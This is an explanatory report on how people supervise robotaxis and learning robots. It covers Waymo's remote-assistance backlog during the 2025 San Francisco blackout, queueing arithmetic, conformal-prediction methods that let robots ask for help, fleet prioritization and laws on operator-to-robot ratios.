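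These examples support using assistants to call for help, talk to police and suggest a way around an obstacle, but not letting one quick answer release a car that has stopped for a safety signal. The software can reject a bad path, and a needless 911 call does little harm, but a wrong "No" removes the only protection in place.

Assistants who can only advise are of limited use when a car has to move immediately. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car got in an ambulance's way. A police officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to turn off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The ambulance found another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. The officer beside the car was best placed to move it. An assistant who could drive it remotely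 at up to 10 miles per hour, as Tesla's can, might have cleared the way sooner, but could also have hit someone in a crowded street while watching delayed video.

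## The San Francisco blackout and the queue for human help

On December 20, 2025, a power failure shut off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross dark intersections by themselves, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation first. That evening they sent so many requests that the assistants fell behind, and cars stopped in the road waiting for answers.

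### From the power failure to the suspension

A fire at a substation caused the blackout. The utility, PG&E, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m., and it peaked two hours later with about 130,000 customers without power, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's blog post about the outage, explains that the company added the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages. A car that had sent a request stayed where it was until an assistant replied.

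The best timeline comes from a filing that Waymo (2026) made to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. For the first few hours, the cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose far above normal and the assistants took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking its cars or recalling them to the depot. The company resumed service the next day in most of the city.

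Neither the filing nor the blog post explains why the surge came two hours after the outage peaked. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the intersections harder for the software to judge. Traffic probably contributed too. One passenger told Transport Topics that his car kept moving through a quieter area, then stopped at a very busy dark intersection.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or almost two per car. These stops totaled at least 53 hours. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

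Some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The cars therefore handled most dark signals without a long wait, but the minority that waited still caused serious trouble. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, including some parked out of the way of traffic.

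Waymo has not disclosed how many requests the cars sent or how long the assistants took to answer them. It treated even the number of stops as confidential at a conference with the commission on January 9, but released that number three weeks later.

### What the stopped cars blocked

San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

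Firefighters can call Waymo and ask it to move a car, but the phone line was also overloaded. The city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said the mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

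Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to first responders. A phone line is a poor backup for remote assistance if both are overloaded at the same time.

### How a queue forms within minutes

Waymo has published too little information to reconstruct its queue, but an invented example shows how quickly one can form. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road and 70 assistants on duty, and each answer takes 20 seconds. One assistant can give three answers a minute, so 70 can give 210 a minute.

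If each car asks for help once every 30 minutes, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute. This keeps about 33 assistants busy and leaves the others free for the next car. If each car asks once every 10 minutes, the fleet sends 300 requests a minute. Handling them would take 100 assistants, more than are available, so the queue grows by more than 80 cars in the first minute.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. Each moving car sends one every 10 minutes, so requests fall to the 210 a minute that the assistants can handle when 2,100 cars are moving. The assistants are helping another 70, which leaves 3,000 − 2,100 − 70 = 830 cars waiting. At 210 answers a minute, each of them waits about four minutes. If the cars send requests at random moments, the queue reaches half its final length in about seven minutes and 95 percent of it in half an hour.

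The table shows the same fleet at other rates. The first column gives the average time a car drives between receiving one answer and sending its next question.

| One request per car every | Assistants needed to keep up | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33 | almost none | almost none |
| 20 minutes | 50 | almost none | almost none |
| 15 minutes | 67 | about 6 | 2 seconds |
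| 12 minutes | 83 | 410 | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 830 | 4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 1,880 | 9 minutes |

When each car needs help every 12 minutes instead of every 15, requests rise by only 25 percent, but the average wait rises from two seconds to two minutes. A manager who watched only the waiting times would see almost no sign of a problem until nearly all the assistants were busy.

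The example assumes that any assistant can answer any question, that assistants don't slow down under pressure, and that a car drives off as soon as it gets an answer. The last assumption is the least realistic in a blackout. Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears the third car in a line before the first, the third car still can't move, and by the time it can, the answer may be out of date. If a quarter of the answers are wasted this way and those cars have to ask again, the queue settles at about 1,350 cars instead of 830.

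Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He was speculating about Waymo, but the arithmetic supports the general point, since an assistant who starts with the car at the front of each line gets more cars moving with the same number of answers.

A shared pool of assistants can also spread a local problem to other cities. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in a blackout and request help every 2 minutes, while the other 2,200 are elsewhere and request it every 30 minutes. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, every car waits about 3.2 minutes, including those outside the blackout. At any moment, about 460 cars are waiting in the blackout and 210 elsewhere. Waymo's filing covers only the affected part of San Francisco, so it doesn't show whether this happened. A company could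 prevent the delays from spreading by reserving some assistants for each city, but then fewer would be available to help with the blackout.

### Why averages fail when every car asks for the same reason

On an ordinary day, one car requests help with a double-parked truck and another with some traffic cones, and neither request makes the other more likely. When requests are independent like this, the number of cars needing help at once tends to stay near its average. In the example with one request every 30 minutes, that average is about 33 cars, and the chance that more than 70 need an assistant at the same moment is roughly one in 100 million.

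Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan their staffing, to estimate how many remote operators a fleet needs. The formula takes the number of operators, *m*, and the average number needed to handle the requests, *a*. If cars send 195 requests a minute and each takes a third of a minute, *a* is 65. The probability that a request has to wait is

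P = B / (S + B)

where B = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a), and S is the sum of a^i / i! for every *i* from 0 to *m* − 1. The average wait over all requests is

W = P × (time per request) / (m − a)

With 70 operators and a load of 65, about four requests in ten wait, and the average wait is about two seconds. The wait depends heavily on the spare capacity, *m* − *a*, and grows without limit in the formula as *a* approaches *m*. The formula no longer applies once *a* reaches *m*, so the example with 830 waiting cars had to account for waiting cars not asking again.

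Goodall applied the formula to all the driving in the United States, as if every car were automated. He assumed that cars would request help as often as Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated driving in 2018, once every 397 hours. If each request took five minutes, the country would need about 19,000 operators across all shifts to look after 25 million cars at the busiest hour. Making the target for missed requests ten million times stricter added only 6.3 percent to the number of operators, because requests from so many independent cars arrive at a nearly constant rate.

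He also tested a sudden emergency, in which an attack puts a million extra cars on the road at the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57 percent of requests had to wait, but the average wait was only eight seconds. During the day, the average was less than one second.

These results are reassuring only because Goodall kept the number of requests per car at its usual level. The San Francisco blackout raised that number. If the million extra cars each requested help once an hour because of the emergency, they would send about 16 times as many requests as all the cars in the country do in the busiest hour of a normal day. Goodall's model is still useful for routine staffing and for events such as holidays and snowstorms, when a company can schedule more operators in advance.

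In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) also studied how many people a remote support center for driverless vehicles needs. Staffing is much harder when requests arrive in large batches. Suppose a center has 70 assistants for 800 cars, and every car asks one question an hour, all at the same moment. The assistants are busy only 6 percent of the time, yet the cars wait an average of about 1 minute 45 seconds, and the last ones wait more than three and a half minutes. If the batch doubles, the center needs roughly twice the staff to keep the wait the same. When requests are independent, a company that doubles its fleet usually needs less than twice as many spare staff.

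Robotaxis from one company are likely to request human help in batches because they all run the same software. A rule that makes one car stop and request help will make others in the same situation do so too. A hundred human drivers at dark signals would vary in caution, and most would decide for themselves when to go.

### Later mass stalls

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

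*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, although police reported no injuries.

Some passengers got help much faster than others. One reached a person about ten seconds after pressing the emergency button, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

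Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the same Chinese news site, 凤凰网, gives the same explanation and says that the lost connection triggered the cars' minimal risk response, which was to stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by early September.

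If Zhu is right, a larger staff would not have helped in Wuhan. The assistants in San Francisco answered too slowly, but when the connection fails they can't answer at all, and every car that needs help waits until the connection returns or someone reaches it on foot. The cars need a fallback that works without a connection, such as pulling off the main road before stopping. Losing the connection is a danger in San Francisco too, where the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo blamed the backlog, not a lost connection.

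China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks after the Wuhan failure (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). By late July it was granting them again (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in some outlying districts with simpler traffic. Limiting where the cars drive should make another breakdown less disruptive, whatever caused the first one.

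Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026. Dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of charge and blocked the road (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Remote assistants can't help a car with an empty battery. It has to wait for a tow truck, and there may be a queue for those too.

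### More assistants

In the example with 830 waiting cars, 35 more assistants would reduce the average wait to less than a second. But the company would need to hire nearly 150 people to keep 35 more on duty around the clock, for an event that might happen once a year. Even those extra assistants would not be enough if each car requested help every 5 minutes instead of every 10 in the next emergency.

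The company could instead keep people on call. If 70 extra assistants logged in half an hour after the surge began, the queue would already be near its full length, but they could clear it in about five minutes. On-call staff therefore can't prevent the first jam, but they can keep it from lasting all evening. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo needed to be able to expand its workforce in emergencies. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added.

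### Fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars request human help less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information about why the signals are dark. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

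This is probably the most effective remedy for another blackout, because it removes the requests instead of answering them faster. Waymo's human supervision had failed under load, and the company responded by giving the cars more autonomy.

Nickerson and Skiena (2005) had noted an irony in such arrangements in *Attention and Communication*. A person's judgment becomes more valuable as a situation gets more complex, but a system designed to spare an overloaded operator gives the decision to the machine at that moment.

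Whether Waymo's change is safe depends on how useful the confirmations were. If assistants almost always told the cars to go, the checks caused a traffic jam for very little benefit. If they correctly held back one car in a thousand, then removing the check from 7,000 crossings would let about seven cars go when they shouldn't. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often its assistants answered "no" at dark signals and how often they were right. The 7,000 successful crossings are weaker evidence, because assistants approved some of them beforehand.

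### One answer for many cars

Marking a blackout region works like sending one answer to every car there, and a company could do the same for a single intersection. One San Francisco resident told Fortune that he saw five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. An assistant who confirmed that the traffic signal there was out could have answered all five cars at once. If every answer in the example served five cars, 70 assistants could handle 1,050 requests a minute.

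But only some answers apply to more than one car. A dark signal affects every car at the intersection, while a pedestrian may be in front of only one. A mistake in a shared answer also reaches every car that receives it. If the assistant in Austin had wrongly told every nearby car that the school bus had no active signals, several might have driven past it. Batch answers are therefore best for facts about a place, and each car should still check whether its own path is clear.

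### Taking cars off the road early

Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the San Francisco jam an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo waited almost an hour after requests surged. Its representatives said at the hearing that it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

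Delaying the suspension of a service can do more harm than good. In the example, only 2,100 cars are moving once the queue has formed. If the company parked the other 900, just as many would be moving, the average wait would fall to a few seconds, and almost no cars would be stuck at intersections.

Getting the cars off the road is difficult because a car driving back to its depot crosses more dark intersections and may request help at each one, and the depot may have no power either. Parking at the nearest safe place is usually better. Nickerson and Skiena described a similar rule for vehicles that need an operator at difficult points such as traffic circles. If the operator is busy with another vehicle, the vehicle pulls over before it reaches the difficult point. A robotaxi could do the same whenever the queue for help is too long, and wait at the curb instead of in the intersection.

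Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should let it act sooner, as long as someone has decided in advance how many requests are enough to start parking cars. During the blackout, Waymo's own facilities were losing power at 3 p.m., so it could have reduced the fleet two hours before the surge.

### Tests before a permit

Koopman said the failure was entirely foreseeable. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quoted Missy Cummings, who had studied waiting times in the drone experiments, as saying that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operators. Two months before the blackout, Smith and the legal scholar Matthew Wansley had proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, to find out whether they could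 cope before a real one happened.

A regulator could make such a test a condition for granting a permit or for adding more cars. The company would have to show how many cars would stop, where, and for how long if every traffic signal in a city failed and half the assistants lost their connection. China is moving toward a similar requirement. A draft national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

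The test has to use the full size of the planned fleet. With 1,000 cars each sending a request every 10 minutes, 38 of the 70 assistants in the example would be free, and no car would wait. With 3,000 cars sending requests equally often, 830 would be waiting. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages because there were few enough for the staff to handle, so that success did little to show what would happen when a third of the city lost power.

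## Learning robots that ask a person for help

In San Francisco, robotaxis asked for help so often that the people helping them couldn't keep up. A robot can also fail to ask when it should, and operators who wait for a call, like those in Seoul and at Waymo, may then miss the problem. Deciding when to ask is especially hard for software that learned from examples, because nobody wrote down the conditions under which it works.

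Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers train it largely by having it imitate human demonstrations. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that imitation doesn't explicitly teach the model whether its own attempt will succeed, so a robot can miss an object and keep issuing commands with high confidence. Confidence is a number the model assigns to an action. According to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), this number should match how often the robot succeeds, so 95 percent confidence should mean success in 95 percent of cases.

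### Keeping every action that passes a threshold

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a way to use a language model's confidence scores even when they don't match how often the model is right. Their system, KnowNo, relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to work out which options a robot can safely rule out. The language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person for help.

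The threshold is calculated from cases in which people have marked the right action. Suppose there are nine such cases, and the model gave the right actions confidences of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.12. If the robot's owner accepts an error rate of 20 percent, the threshold is the second-lowest confidence, 0.30. In a new case of the same kind, the right action's confidence is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when added to these nine. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20 percent of the time.

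The table shows how this threshold works for a robot with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl in front of it. The confidence values are invented, and the person wants the plastic bowl in each case.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.42 | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.90 | 0.05 | Uses the plastic bowl |
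| "Heat my soup" | 0.08 | 0.88 | Uses the metal bowl without asking |

With *N* past cases and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*th lowest confidence, where *k* is ε(*N* + 1) rounded down. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, so an accepted error rate of 15 percent would give the 60th lowest. They set the threshold slightly lower than this because an unlucky sample could make it too high.

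The method works even with a poor model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last options on the list regardless of their content, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent. A worse model therefore takes more human time but doesn't cause more errors, as long as the guarantee holds.

### What the guarantee leaves out

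The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not its skill in carrying it out. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues aimed for 85 percent success. The robot ended up with the right plan in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in only 76 percent.

The kitchen robot asked for help in 67 percent of trials, and a robot arm that sorted toy food in several steps asked at least once in 92 percent. An operator could hardly leave such robots alone for long. These tests used a language model from 2023, and a better one would presumably ask less often.

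The promised success rate is an average over all tasks, including those in which a person helped. In 100 kitchen trials, the robot would act alone in 33 and have the wrong plan in 13. If all 13 errors came when it acted alone, almost 40 percent of its unassisted decisions would be wrong. The real share may be much lower, because some errors occur when the robot asks for help after ruling out the right option, and the person can then halt it. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone.

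It also assumes that the person answers correctly, which Waymo's assistant in Austin did not.

The most serious limitation is that new cases must resemble the calibration cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of protection depends on how much the pattern of the robot's errors has changed. Starting a robot farther from obstacles, for example, may make little difference. But if a tenth of the tasks in a new building involved objects about which the model is always confidently wrong, an 80 percent guarantee would fall to 72 percent, and the robot would ask for no extra help with those objects.

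### Alarms for errors that build up gradually

*CoFineLLM* (2025) extends this approach by using conformal prediction while fine-tuning the language model that plans the robot's actions. Other researchers study vision-language-action models, which don't choose from a short written list. *INSIGHT* (2025) explains that KnowNo's method doesn't apply directly to these models because their errors often build up during a movement, as when a gripper drifts slightly out of line. Robots that use them need an alarm that runs throughout the movement.

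*FailureSpot* (2026) computes a failure score at each moment and compares it with a threshold based on successful runs. The threshold varies over time because some stages of a normal task produce higher scores than others.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds work on new tasks. On tasks like those used for calibration, one standard conformal method kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57 to 71 percent of runs. On unfamiliar tasks, the standard methods did so in at most 21 percent.

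Their own alarm is a small network that reads the robot model's internal activity. They trained it on what happens before a failure so that it would learn warning signs and not just what a failed attempt looks like. They also set limits on both false alarms and missed failures. If the data can't support both limits, the method gives no threshold, which warns engineers before they put the robot to work. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. When the method did give a threshold, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar ones, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of runs.

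Even this alarm missed most of a real robot's failures on unfamiliar tasks, where the robot is most likely to need help. It caught about 48 percent of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26 percent on unfamiliar ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. An alarm that went off at random would catch about 20 percent at most.

False alarms also become a larger share of the operator's work as robots improve. Suppose a robot fails at 50 of 1,000 tasks, and its alarm catches 80 percent of failures but also goes off in 10 percent of successful tasks. The operator gets 40 useful alarms and 95 false ones, and 10 failures raise no alarm. If better training cuts the failures to 10, the operator gets 8 useful alarms and 99 false ones. An operator who finds nothing wrong in about 12 of every 13 alarms may start to dismiss them too quickly.

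### Sending people to the robots that need them most

When several robots need help and few operators are free, somebody has to decide which robot comes first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, gave this job to software that ranks the whole fleet at every step and sends free supervisors to the top of the list:

1. Robots that have failed and can't continue until someone resets them.
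2. Robots in situations where the control model is uncertain. The software trains several versions of the model on different parts of the data and measures how much they disagree.
3. Robots that are likely to fail soon, according to a separate network trained on earlier failures.

A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time to prevent constant switching between robots. Each correction becomes training data for the model all the robots share, so helping one robot can improve the rest. Early in training, the software leaves failed robots waiting and has supervisors teach the others, because a robot with a poor model would soon fail again after a reset.

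Hoque and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors. It produced up to 8.8 times as many successes per unit of supervisor time as other methods. With one supervisor for the 100 robots, robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, so resets took up all of the supervisor's time.

The supervisors in the simulation were computer programs that switched between robots instantly and always understood the situation, unlike the people in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. With four real robot arms and two people, the ranking only slightly outperformed the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves. The model then becomes uncertain which to make, even though any of them would work and it needs no help.

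The ranking didn't always produce the best-trained robots either. In a follow-up test without further teaching, a simulated hand turning a cube succeeded 6,033 times after training with the ranking and 7,360 times after training with help sent at random.

A robot that is confidently wrong could be ranked last for human help. Under the Fleet-DAgger rules, a robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. A company could instead have idle supervisors look at robots picked at random.

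More recent work has moved toward larger fleets. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, human operators monitor the robots and take over when necessary. The software learns from the operators' corrections but filters out the hesitant movements around the moment of takeover. *HECTOR* (2026) presents a way for the operator and the fleet to send requests to each other, and notes that researchers have hardly explored this for large, mixed fleets in changing conditions.

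*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how much of one operator's time ten learning robots would take. On a test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten would take 31 percent of the operator's time (10 × 42 / 1,365). For three other tasks, the figure ranged from 8.5 to 24 percent. According to the paper, these averages set no upper limit on how many robots might ask for help at once or how long they would wait.

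### Written rules and force limits

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) let language models choose tasks for robots in four office buildings. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks such as picking up a sponge, with more than 20 robots working at the busiest times. Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

One model described what a robot's camera showed, and another proposed tasks. The second model's written instructions were not to let the robot injure anyone, and to avoid living things, sharp objects, electrical devices and anything heavier than a book. A further check, also by a language model, was supposed to reject unsuitable proposals. In a sample of 259 proposals, 31 were unsuitable, and the check caught only 17 of them. The other 14 were all tasks meant for human teleoperators, who refused to do them.

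Ahn and colleagues therefore added protections that worked regardless of the language models' output. A robot stopped moving if the force on its joints passed a set limit. People removed dangerous objects from the rooms, and anyone nearby could press an emergency stop button. A supervisor had to keep all the robots in sight unless barriers surrounded them.

The figure of three to five robots per person therefore applies to supervisors in the same room. It is also weak evidence about learned control, because a simple scripted program made most of the attempts. A learned model controlled the robot in only 936 attempts and succeeded in less than 5 percent of them.

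### Two people and twelve robots

A more recent system relies less on robots to recognize when they are in trouble. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots that were learning laboratory chores. One person, the floor operator, walked among the robots, watched for mistakes and reset the equipment. When a robot was about to fail, the floor operator pressed a key on a portable keyboard, and the system connected that robot to the second person, the teleoperator, who sat elsewhere with a virtual-reality headset and steered it out of trouble. Software could also request a takeover, and it learned when to do so from the floor operator's key presses.

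This division of labor saves the teleoperator from walking around and resetting equipment. Zhai and colleagues say that training a skilled teleoperator can take weeks or months, and that the floor operator learns the robots' weaknesses by watching them all day. The floor operator can then set up the situations where the robots fail most often, so the teleoperator can demonstrate what to do.

The robots learned from these corrections and from selected parts of their own unassisted attempts. A separate model, VLAC-CUT, removed the parts where a robot stood idle or made a mistake and kept those where it made progress or recovered. The stirrer task took one round of training and the others took two. The middle column of success rates shows what the last round would have achieved with human corrections but without the robots' own attempts.

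| Task | Success before | Last round, corrections only | Last round, full method | Tasks completed per hour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% | 10 → 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 60% | 90% | 13 → 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% | 14 → 37 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | 66 → 112 |

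These gains are large, but they required between 230 and 652 human corrections per task. The success rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which is consistent with 20 trials each. If so, chance could explain part of a 20-point difference.

The comparison supports filtering the robots' own attempts. It doesn't test the division of work between the two people, because both versions used it. To show that specializing helps, Zhai and colleagues would have to compare this division with two people who each do both jobs for six robots.

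The filtering dealt with a side effect of teaching robots to recover. After the first round, the robots succeeded more often, but on three of the four tasks they took longer, because they had learned to make a mistake and then correct it. On the refrigerator task, the average time rose from 72 to 85 seconds, then fell to 67 after the second round.

### Who should start an intervention

Unlike a KnowNo robot, which asks for help, HELP relies on its floor operator to decide when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how people with different levels of experience make that decision. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each by setting a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more ground the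 robot covered.

The 11 novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The 5 experienced operators and the 11 people with intermediate experience gave it more time to free itself. The area the robot covered after a novice intervened was not significantly different from the area it covered when left alone, while the other two groups improved its performance. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediate group. These averages are rough because eight people's ratings were missing, but they suggest that an operator's confidence, like a robot's, can be a poor guide to performance.

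Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Experienced operators were more inclined to step in without a request, although the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system should allow both requests from the robot and unprompted intervention by the operator. The study measured only preferences, and no robot in it asked for help, so it can't show whether requests would have improved the novices' timing.

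The third tunnel system is a better argument for allowing both. There the robot didn't get stuck until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. A robot that is moving normally has no obvious reason to ask for help. People who are allowed to step in unasked can catch such a mistake, but only a few participants noticed and corrected it, and on average the robot did better alone in this system than with human help.

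### Checks that don't use the robot's confidence

A second alarm helps only if it catches failures that the first misses. If a robot's alarm misses 20 of every 100 failures, adding a second that also misses 20 percent, but independently, would leave 4 undetected. If both alarms rely on the same model's representation of the scene, they may miss the same 20. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two failure scores and raises the alarm if either is too high. This should catch more failures than one score alone, but how many more depends on how often both scores miss the same failure.

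A separate model that checks the result could help, but such models are still better at recognizing success than failure. On a test with 3,515 robot recordings, one such model, VLAC-CUT, scored 90 percent at recognizing successful endings and 61 percent at recognizing failed or incomplete ones, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

Simpler physical checks can detect particular errors more reliably. A pressure sensor can show that the gripper is empty when the control model is still moving the arm as if it held a cup. A time limit can stop a robot that keeps repeating the same failed movement, and a force limit like AutoRT's can stop an arm that is pressing against something the camera missed. Like the independent monitor in a Simplex system, these checks do not rely on the learned model to detect its own errors.

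None of them would keep the metal bowl out of the microwave, because the robot would pick it up and put it down without trouble. To prevent such errors, the owner can require a person's approval before the robot starts the microwave, however confident the robot is. Operators can also check a random sample of the tasks the robot did without asking for help. If 2 percent of those tasks go wrong, checking 150 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Checking comes too late to prevent that error, but it can reveal a problem that the robot's requests for help never would.

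## Laws on how many robots one person may supervise

Companies save money by assigning more robots to each operator, so some governments don't leave the number entirely to them. The simplest rules set a fixed number and allow exceptions, or require a minimum ratio of staff to vehicles. Others specify what a supervisor must be able to do, but not for how many robots. A few regulate operators through qualifications, reports and deadlines for answering. The table lists the main examples as they stood in early December 2026.

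| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US small-drone rule, section 107.35 | One drone per pilot, unless the regulator grants a waiver | In force since 2016 |
| US rule for drones flying out of sight, Part 108 | No more drones per person than that person can handle safely | Proposed in August 2025, not final |
| China's guidelines for automated taxis | At least one remote safety operator for every three cars | Issued for trial use in December 2023 |
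| Germany's Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l | A person must be able to approve certain maneuvers and switch off the automated driving | In force since 2021 |
| EU machinery regulation, 2023/1230 | Autonomous mobile machines must have a function for remote supervision | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |
| California's rule on first responders | Robotaxi companies must connect them to a person within 30 seconds | In force since July 2026 |

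### One drone per pilot

In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, limited each pilot to one small drone at a time under section 107.35 of its small-drone rules, known as Part 107. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, an aviation lawyer's annotated copy of the section, shows that the limit covers the pilot in command, anyone handling the controls, and the observer who helps to watch the drone. According to FAA guidance, the limit applies even when the drones are automated. A company may fly many drones at once if each has its own pilot.

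Pilots and observers under Part 107 have to watch both the drone and the sky around it so that the drone doesn't hit a manned aircraft. The FAA argued that a second drone would split their attention. It also worried that if one drone lost its link in a system that controls several together, the whole system might break down and the pilot could lose control of all of them.

Several companies objected. Amazon said the FAA was wrongly assuming that somebody had to steer each drone constantly by hand. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that technology could more than make up for the attention each drone lost. The FAA replied that none of the more than 4,500 comments it had received on its drone rules contained data showing the technology was safe. Researchers had published most of the fan-out experiments by then, but those used simulated robots and provided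 little evidence of how often a pilot with several real drones would miss an approaching helicopter.

The lack of data was a fair reason for caution in 2016, although the rule also made data harder to collect. The argument about attention is strongest when the pilot prevents collisions mainly by watching the drone, because nobody can watch two drones in different parts of the sky at once. It is weaker for a drone that detects and avoids other aircraft automatically.

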